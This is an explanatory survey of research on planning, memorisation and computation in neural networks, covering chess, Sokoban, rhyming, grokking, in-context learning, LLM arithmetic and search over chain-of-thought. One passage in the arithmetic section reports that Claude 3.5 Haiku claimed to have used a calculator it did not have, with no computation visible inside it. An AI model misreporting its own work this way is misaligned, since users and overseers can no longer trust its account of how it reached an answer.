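Copying the activations on the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the odds of the right first move, on average by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The square that the researchers had changed and the square where the first move lands also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle would on average have reduced a 50% probability only to about 37%.

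The network can also carry this information back to the first move. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often links the third move's landing square to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set just that link to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability given to the correct move. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together did much less damage.

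A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The three results are strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are not typical of chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also examined only the best line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares it with others.

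Cruz (2025) tested for longer look-ahead in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Patching the fifth move's landing square still affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could also detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and the network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit at around seven moves.

Cruz then tested whether the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which the network chose with a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. These are only two short lines, though, while a tree search compares hundreds or thousands of positions.

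A network can also find the right move and still play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. Its rating rose from about 1,000 in the middle layers to 2,268 at the output. But they collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final output did not. Luck could explain some of these, since each of the fifteen layers is another chance to hit on the right move. But in 63% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first halfway through the last layer.

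The look-ahead seemed to work in these puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The difference was in the later layers, which increasingly favoured safe moves over attacking ones. Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference and recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 that it had solved without it, so favouring safe moves is sometimes right.

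Leela's tree search would have corrected most of these errors. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data, it gave the right move 93% of its visits on average. Calculation inside the network is one of several influences on the output, and a learned pattern that usually works can override it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Clearer evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level impossible. Most of the research uses DRC, a type of agent that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC is a recurrent network, meaning it carries activations over from one step to the next. The usual version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. DRC learns from rewards alone, with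 no search program and no built-in model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call a model-free agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and another to predict which way it would next push a box off that square. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

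When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once during the first few steps, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. The researchers picked these examples by eye, so their interventions are stronger evidence.

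The researchers tested interventions on 400 levels that had a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent, and in the other half they were for a box. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

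| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on standard hard levels. A probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to change a box's direction changed what the agent did 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when an edit to any of the three other directions could count as a success, to make allowance for pushes that would obviously ruin the level.

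A probe can read information from a network without showing that the network uses it. The probe for the agent's own path reached an F1 score of 72, where 100 means no false or missed predictions, but changing the path worked only 7% of the time. A later study of the same network found that the stored path affects the agent's moves only when the agent is not pushing a box, which may explain the low success rate. Bush and colleagues' intervention may have worked so well because the agent was walking toward the boxes in the levels they built for its route.

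That later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's weights to find out how it builds a plan. The network stores its activations in 96 grids, each with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, high numbers mark the future path of a box or the agent. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The network builds its plan in four ways that overlap in time.

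1. Starting: some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and mark a few squares next to each.
2. Extending: other weights continue a path by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Straight continuations are stronger than turns, so paths mostly turn when they can't go on.
3. Pruning: walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend paths also carry these numbers back along a path, which erases it and lets another route take over.
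4. Choosing: if two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

The extending weights encode where a push sends a box, which is part of a model of the game, although nobody gave the network one. The network also produces candidate routes while solving the level and drops some of them, so it is planning by the definition used here.

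However, the agent judges routes crudely. The 2024 study looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, though the researchers had low confidence in that result. According to the 2025 study, the agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. The researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

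A language model produces one token at a time, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes looks for a rhyme before it reaches the last word of a line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Researchers traced the model's computation with a second network, which imitates the model using 30 million features that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of that line.

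The team then suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, which led it toward "habit" and changed the words that came before. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, injecting "green" changed the whole second line to suit the new ending, from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

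Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether other models do the same. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if the model's internal representation of it causes the model to write the word later and shapes the words before it to fit. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the word.

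The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases a model had got right, and amplifying them helped in cases it had got wrong. But this kind of planning extends only one word ahead.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering it toward a different rhyme worked in about 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of each steered line and found that the rest of the line led to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. In most cases the model seemed to start the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line shortly before the rhyming word.

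The other two studies disagree with each other. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in all kinds of models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models in more than ten sizes. A probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But swapping in activations from a prompt with another rhyme showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information.

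The methods may explain part of the disagreement. Steering can push a network harder than its own activations ever do, so a model may respond to it at a place that normally has little influence. Swapping uses the model's own activations, so it is probably the better guide to what the model normally does. On the evidence from swapping, planning a whole line ahead is uncommon in open models up to about 30 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 are much larger and may well plan more, since the ability grew with size in the Qwen models.

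### Planning or shortcuts of fixed depth

Much of this evidence also fits a network that relies on learned shortcuts rather than a general ability to plan. A 15-layer network can do only a limited number of calculation steps in one pass, and it may have learned shortcuts for familiar patterns, such as a sacrifice followed by a capture and a checkmate. Such a shortcut would represent the third move, and disrupting it would change the first.

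Cruz found some support for this in Leela. Different attention heads handle different patterns of landing squares, and the head in layer 12 matters most when checkmate is near. But that head seems to respond to the same pattern at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests a more general rule. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

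Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that models use different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for rhyming. The researchers suggest that models learn to plan separately for each common task, and only when they can no longer improve their predictions in simpler ways.

One way to separate the two explanations is to give the network extra time, because a planner should improve if it can keep working, while a shortcut gives its answer after a fixed number of steps. This test doesn't work on Leela's network, which makes a single pass. A language model makes another pass for every token it writes, so planning in its written working is a separate question.

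Researchers can run this test on the Sokoban agent by showing it the same board several times before letting it move. When Bush and colleagues gave it five of these thinking steps, the plans they decoded with probes became steadily more accurate. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a larger gain on levels with long solutions. The agent solved some levels only with the extra steps; without them, it pushed the first box onto a target too early.

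The agent sometimes gains planning time by walking in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step costs it some reward. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts a circle and improve faster than usual while it walks. When the agent was forced to take six thinking steps, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared. The benefit of waiting is limited, and success fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

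A second test of internal planning is whether the network compares branches. Leela shows some sign of comparing two lines of play, and in the Sokoban network, competing routes suppress each other. Claude had "rabbit" and "habit" active together as candidate rhymes, but that doesn't show that it predicted how the line of verse would turn out with each.

The third test is to set problems longer than any in training. The Sokoban agent trained on 10 × 10 boards with four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers with probes so it could accept larger boards, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. The largest had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original limits. Shortcuts fitted to small boards would probably not do this well.

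Yet the same network failed on much simpler levels made of one long zigzag corridor. It solved every such level up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. Later work on the network's weights suggests a cause. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the agent could hold longer paths stable and solved a 40 × 40 level. The network had apparently learned a way of building paths that works at almost any length, but its weights were too weak for it to work much beyond the size of the boards it trained on.

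## When does a trained network recall an answer, and when does it compute one?

The Sokoban network learned a way of building paths that works on boards it never saw in training. Training does not guarantee this, because it only pushes a network toward right answers on the training examples, and a large enough network can memorise those. A network that memorised its examples and one that learned a rule give the same answers in training and differ only on new problems. Researchers have studied the difference most closely in small arithmetic tables, where they can list every possible problem and hold some back from training.

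### From a memorised table to a formula

In modular arithmetic, counting starts again at 0 after the largest number, much as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the sum 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of this kind. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not indicate that 5 comes after 4. In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost everything right. They called this late improvement grokking.

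The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For one table, when the training set was about 25–30% of all entries, removing one more percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table takes five to eight times as long to generalise as one trained on 30%. On some tables, the network failed to generalise. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised the training entries but found no pattern in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

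In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer to find out what it had learned after grokking. They had trained it on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The transformer adds a and b in four steps.

1. It places each number on a circle. For a chosen whole number k, called a frequency, the number a goes to the angle 2πka/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
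2. It adds the two angles by using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, just as 113 leads back to 0.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for all others.
4. It repeats this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and picks the c with the highest total.

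One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, so small errors in the network's calculations don't change which answer scores highest.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed all the others, so those had only added noise. Nobody had given the network any trigonometry, so the procedure was new to it, although people have known the identities for centuries.

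The researchers could then look for the formula in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without those frequencies.

| Phase | Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | It stores the training sums and does not use the five frequencies | Low |
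| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The formula develops and gradually takes over the training sums | Still low |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

The sudden jump in accuracy thus comes at the end of a gradual change. For thousands of training passes, the network is developing a formula, but its memorised answers still cause errors on new sums. Anyone who checked only its answers during this time would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing beyond the table.

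### Why the formula wins

The usual explanation for grokking involves weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights. Instead of reducing only the error, training reduces

error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the formula gets the same confident answers from smaller weights than memorising does. The network learns to memorise first because that is quicker. Once the formula exists, training can reduce the penalty by strengthening the formula and weakening the memorised answers, with no loss of accuracy on the training sums.

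Memorising needs larger weights with every sum added to the training set, while the formula needs the same weights for ten thousand sums as for a thousand. There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorising needs smaller weights than the formula. Varma and colleagues drew two predictions from this and tested both.

Researchers first trained a network on the whole table, so that it learned the formula, and then continued training it on a small part of the same table. Although the smaller set was consistent with the formula, the network went back to memorising when the set was below a certain size, and its accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold.

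They also trained new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, close to the critical size. If the two solutions are about equally efficient there, a network might end up with a mixture of them. At least six of 200 runs did, including one that settled at 83% accuracy on new sums. That is a small share, but the theory implied only that mixtures were possible.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues did not use it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also cites an experiment in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay while its weights grew. However, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the weights shrank between memorising and generalising in all 14 tracked runs with a clear delay. The faster they shrank, the sooner the network generalised. Varma and colleagues accept that their account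 is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, itself favours efficient solutions.

A different theory concerns why the formula takes so long to appear. Early in training, a network behaves roughly like a kernel method, which compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network in this state can't do well on modular addition unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all the pairs. In the paper's experiments, networks left this state only after they had memorised the training set. This fits with the theory of weight size, which explains why the formula replaces memorisation once the network can form it.

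Grokking is an unusually clean case because the task has one efficient general solution and one less efficient memorised one, with nothing in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as the setting in which researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism as it forms. Varma and colleagues expect language models to have many partial solutions that differ in efficiency and speed of learning, so a sharp switch from memorising to generalising is less likely there.

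### How many tasks a network needs to see

The choice between recalling and computing an answer is harder for language models because they often have to infer the task from the prompt. During in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. It may recognise a task from training or work out a new one.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that could distinguish recall from computation. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its matching hidden number, plus some noise. The transformer has to predict the output for new inputs. The researchers controlled how many different hidden lists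 appeared in training.

A simpler case with one hidden number shows the two ways to do this. Suppose training contained only the tasks "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the prompt gives an example with input 1 and output 5. A model that memorised its tasks weights each task by how well that task fits the example. At the experiment's noise level, "multiply by 3" gets almost all the weight. More examples only make the model more certain of 3, and it can never reach 5.

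The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden number from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly toward zero. It estimates 4 after one such example and about 4.7 after four. Ridge regression works for any hidden number, but it does slightly worse on familiar tasks because it doesn't use what the model could have remembered.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more examples of each task pushed the transformer back toward memorising. Above the threshold, more examples brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

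The threshold is surprisingly low. Doubling the length of the hidden list from 8 to 16 and again to 32 only about doubled the threshold each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the transformer can't have covered that space with stored examples. More weight decay lowered the threshold, as the theory of weight penalties would suggest, and larger networks sometimes had a higher threshold.

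### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula that predicts which strategy a network will use. They treat its output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a general one. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error is on the training tasks. ΔC is the extra complexity of memorising, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor stores every training task, so ΔC grows with the number of tasks. The constants α and γ set how quickly evidence builds up during training, and a third constant inside ΔC sets the strength of the network's bias against complexity.

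Early in training N is small, so the penalty for complexity dominates and the network uses the general rule. As N grows, the better fit of memorising counts for more, until the network switches to it. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC would quadruple the N at which the network switches. When there are so many training tasks that the two predictors nearly agree, ΔL is close to zero and the network may never switch.

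Only the formula's three constants were fitted, using a subset of the training conditions. The formula then predicted the transformers' outputs very closely in three kinds of task, accounting for about 97% of the variation in linear regression. Larger networks behaved as if complexity carried a smaller penalty, and they memorised more.

The formula also led Wurgaft and colleagues to disagree with Raventós and colleagues, who had concluded that a network trained on enough different tasks only moves closer to the general method. In one of the Wurgaft group's own settings, where networks guessed the mix of coloured balls in an urn, those trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorising. The drift may be too slow to notice in ordinary training runs.

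In grokking, the network goes from memorising to a general rule, but in the regression tasks it goes from a general rule to memorising. This is probably because the general formula for modular addition fits the training sums as well as memorising does, and is simpler. In the regression tasks, remembering the training tasks gives better predictions on them than any general rule can. Longer training therefore favours the solution with the better balance of fit and simplicity, which need not be the general one.

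The formula has been tested only where researchers could write down both strategies in advance, and nobody can list all the strategies a large language model could use.

### Several methods in one network

A network's method can change over time. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences built from ten possible symbols. Each sequence came from a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The number of processes ranged from 4 to 2,048 across training runs.

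The network could retrieve, by working out which training processes the sequence resembles and using their stored probabilities, or it could infer the probabilities from the sequence itself. In either case, it could count single symbols or pairs of neighbouring symbols, which makes four methods. The researchers shuffled the sequence to see whether the network used pairs. Shuffling keeps the number of each symbol but destroys the order, so if the predictions change a lot, they must depend on pairs.

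A weighted mixture of the four methods reproduced the network's predictions almost exactly. The weights changed with the amount of training, the number of processes and the length of the sequence in the prompt. With 128 processes, the network learned to infer from pairs after about 600 training steps, and its error dropped on both old and new processes. With further training, it relied more on retrieval, and its error on new processes rose. The same network can therefore seem to recall or to compute, depending on how long it has been trained and how long the prompt is.

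A network can also choose a method to suit the prompt. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer on regression problems with two noise levels, which require different settings of ridge regression. Its error was close to the best possible at both levels, while transformers trained on only one level did worse on the other.

Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer could do this by fitting several candidate methods to some of the examples in the prompt, testing them on the rest and using the best one. That would be a small search with its own verifier, carried out in a single pass through the network. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) gives a similar construction for copying, in which the network finds which distance back in the sequence best predicts the next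 symbol and copies from there. Trained transformers behaved much like this construction.

Variety in the training data also affects how a network learns to copy. A general copying rule finds the previous appearance of the current symbol and repeats the symbol that followed it. If that earlier appearance is usually at the same position, a network can learn to copy from a fixed position instead. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves for a simplified transformer that training data with too little variety leads to this shortcut, which fails on some sequences unlike those in training.

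### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general training text, and they seem to learn something between a table of answers and a formula. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solves problems such as 226 − 68. The model treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. Memorising every addition with a total of at most 1,000 would take 501,501 entries.

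The researchers found that about 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers accounted for most of its arithmetic. A neuron here is a single activation that responds to certain inputs and makes certain outputs more likely. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to numbers with a particular remainder. No single neuron stores the fact that 226 − 68 is 158, but several partial rules together make that answer the most likely. For example, a rule for the range 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and a rule for results that end in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178.

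The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. The model still solved many of the sums because other rules also supported the right answer. When it made mistakes, it usually had enough relevant rules, but together they gave the right answer too little support.

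In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public copies saved throughout its training, the rules built up gradually, with no sign of grokking. They already explained most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do sums well. Nikankin and colleagues caution that they chose the categories of rule by eye, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

Lindsey and colleagues found a more organised method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the total, and the other works out the last digit exactly from 6 and 9. The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95. The model is computing the answer, and the method works for sums it has never seen, but it differs from the carrying method taught in schools.

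Neither model looks up whole sums, so "recall" describes them poorly. A collection of partial rules is a policy. It covers new sums within the familiar range, but unlike the trigonometric formula, it is not guaranteed to be right everywhere.

A model can't work out which sport Michael Jordan played, so it has to recall the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. The model declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a sport seemingly at random.

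This mechanism can fail without any interference. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name was apparently enough to trigger an answer. A model can also guess an answer instead of computing it. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers saw no sign of a calculation inside the model.

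### Which documents an answer depends on

Another way to distinguish recall from computation is to trace an answer back to the training text. Researchers can estimate a document's influence, which is how much the probability of the answer would change if the document had counted for more or less in training. They estimate this because retraining a large model without each document would be far too expensive.

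*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares which pretraining documents influence a model's answers to factual questions and to questions that need reasoning. The documents that influenced factual answers often contained the answer, while those that influenced reasoning tended to show a procedure for solving that kind of problem, without the answer to the question itself.

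This supports the view that models compute many answers they have never seen. It also suggests that they learn their procedures from worked examples. A model that applies a method learned this way to new numbers is using a known procedure on a new problem, the lowest of the three grades of novelty. Influence estimates can't rule out that the model combined several such methods, because they rank documents and don't show the model's internal steps.

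### Changing the problem

Most users and many researchers can't look inside a model or search its training data, so they have to test it from outside. The simplest test changes the numbers or wording of a known problem but keeps the method the same, for example by asking for 25 instead of 24 in the number puzzle. A model can pass this test with a collection of partial rules. Rewording can also expose a model that relies on familiar phrases, and researchers have tested planning this way by renaming the objects and actions in a puzzle.

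A harder test changes the rules. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 36 + 48 is 85, while in ordinary arithmetic it is 84. Someone who understands carrying can adapt the method, but a large stock of rules for ordinary sums gives the wrong answer. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used tests of this kind and checked whether the model understood the new rule. For base 9, such a check might involve asking the model for the number after 38, which is 40.

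According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), one study tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The models did much worse when the tasks' usual rules were changed, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. GPT-4 usually passed a check of whether it understood the changed rules, so it had not simply misunderstood the question. In most cases the models still did better than chance, which suggests that they combine some general skill with habits that fit only the usual rules.

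The models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, so the gap found in GPT-4 may have narrowed or closed. The design also has a weakness that applies to any model. People make more mistakes in base 9 too, because they have had less practice with it, so a lower score shows that the skill depends on familiar conditions but doesn't prove that the model was reciting answers.

When a model's training data contains test problems, which is called contamination, a high score on those problems can be hard to interpret. In 2025, researchers gave models the beginning of a question from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 math problems, and asked for the rest. Some Qwen models could complete the questions. A half-written problem can be finished in many ways, so a model that reproduces the exact wording has almost certainly seen it before.

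*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) warns that this makes results for the Qwen2.5 models unreliable on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME. Some studies had reported that these models improved on such problems even when training rewarded them at random or for wrong answers. Other models, such as Llama, rarely improved in this way.

If a model can complete the text of a question, the question was in its training data, but the model may still have computed the answer. This test can also miss problems that appeared in the training data in different words. The researchers therefore wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty. A long enough random calculation is almost certainly absent from any training set, so a model that reliably gets such problems right has to compute the answers, although its training text includes many explanations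 of how to add and multiply.

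## Is a reasoning model's written working a search?

Adding two long numbers takes many steps but no search, because the method fixes each step in advance. To make 24 from the hand 3, 3, 8, 8, however, a solver has to pick an opening, find out whether it can lead to 24, and try another if it can't. A network has only a fixed number of layers for each token, but a reasoning model can write down a failed attempt and continue from there. Its chain of thought often contains phrases such as "wait" or "let me try another way". The text is a search if the model generates several candidates, tests them and drops the ones that fail, and if those tests affect its answer.

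### A program that searches over thoughts

The most explicit way to search in text is to have an ordinary program run the search, as in Tree of Thoughts, a method Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. A thought is a coherent piece of text, such as one move in the 24 puzzle. The program prompts a language model for several possible next thoughts, prompts it again to judge how promising each one is, and then chooses which to continue. With beam search, it keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each depth. With depth-first search, it follows the most promising one to its end and backs up only if that fails.

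This is a search whatever happens inside the model, which supplies the policy and the value estimate much as the network does in AlphaGo Zero. But every judgement costs another call to the model. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid these extra calls by using the probability that the model gave each thought when it wrote it. Their program always continues the partial solution with the lowest

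cost = depth / probability of the whole path

Suppose again that the model gives each of the three right moves for 3, 3, 8, 8 a probability of 0.2. The solution has a depth of 3 and a probability of 0.008, and dividing depth by probability gives 3/0.008 = 375. If the tree contains this solution, the program will expand at most 375 states before it finishes. Sampling whole attempts takes 375 moves on average (125 attempts of three moves each), but an unlucky run can take far longer.

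The guarantee is weaker in practice. The program samples at most three next thoughts at each point, and a move with a 0.2 chance of being sampled each time will be missing from all three samples about 51% of the time. All three right moves would therefore enter the tree only about 12% of the time. The program also stops at the first finished answer, even if it is wrong.

Even so, it compared well with depth-first search on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the budget was large enough for depth-first search to reach an answer on every problem, the new method solved at least as many in every comparison, though depth-first search was slightly ahead at a few smaller budgets. On a set of logic questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 70.4% right with the new method and 49.0% with depth-first search. Depth-first search can work through everything below an opening with a probability of 0.51 before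 looking at one with a probability of 0.49.

A search can also save effort by skipping states that resemble earlier ones. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) calculated that the full tree for a 24 puzzle has 3,698 states on average, and that a classical novelty test could prune 88% of them. Their program instead prompts the language model to judge whether each new state is novel compared with a list of earlier ones.

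They tested it mainly on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. With Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode and a depth-first search, pruning cut average token use from 330,000 to 18,000, but the number of solved tasks fell from 47 to 42 out of 50. In another configuration, it fell from 45 to 33. The model reliably recognised repeated states but almost never pruned the other states that the classical test would have removed.

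GPT-5 solved all of Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld problems from a plain prompt, without an external search program. If such models search, they have to do it in the text they write or inside the network.

### Teaching a model to write out a search

Researchers can train a model to write out a search by showing it examples. In 2024, Lucas Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer called Searchformer on records of A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest total of distance so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each record listed the steps A* took on a maze or a Sokoban level, followed by the plan it found. Searchformer learned to write both the steps and the plan. The researchers then trained it on those of its own records that were shorter but still ended in a best possible plan, until it needed fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned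 from.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues did something similar in *Stream of Search*, also in 2024, with the number game Countdown, which is like the 24 puzzle but with a changing target. They trained a model on text from simple search programs, including wrong turns, backtracking and searches that never reached the target. It solved more new problems than a model trained only on the best solutions. After further training on its own successes, it solved some problems that none of the original programs could. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a training framework for correcting mistakes. It uses Blocksworld, Sudoku and graph problems because a program can check the results exactly.

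Reasoning models mostly acquire these habits without such records. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen improved much more. Before the training, it already sometimes checked its results and backtracked, which Llama rarely did. When Llama was first trained briefly on examples of these behaviours, it improved about as much as Qwen did from reinforcement learning, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened habits the models already had, but this experiment doesn't settle whether it can also add abilities.

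### Planning when the names no longer help

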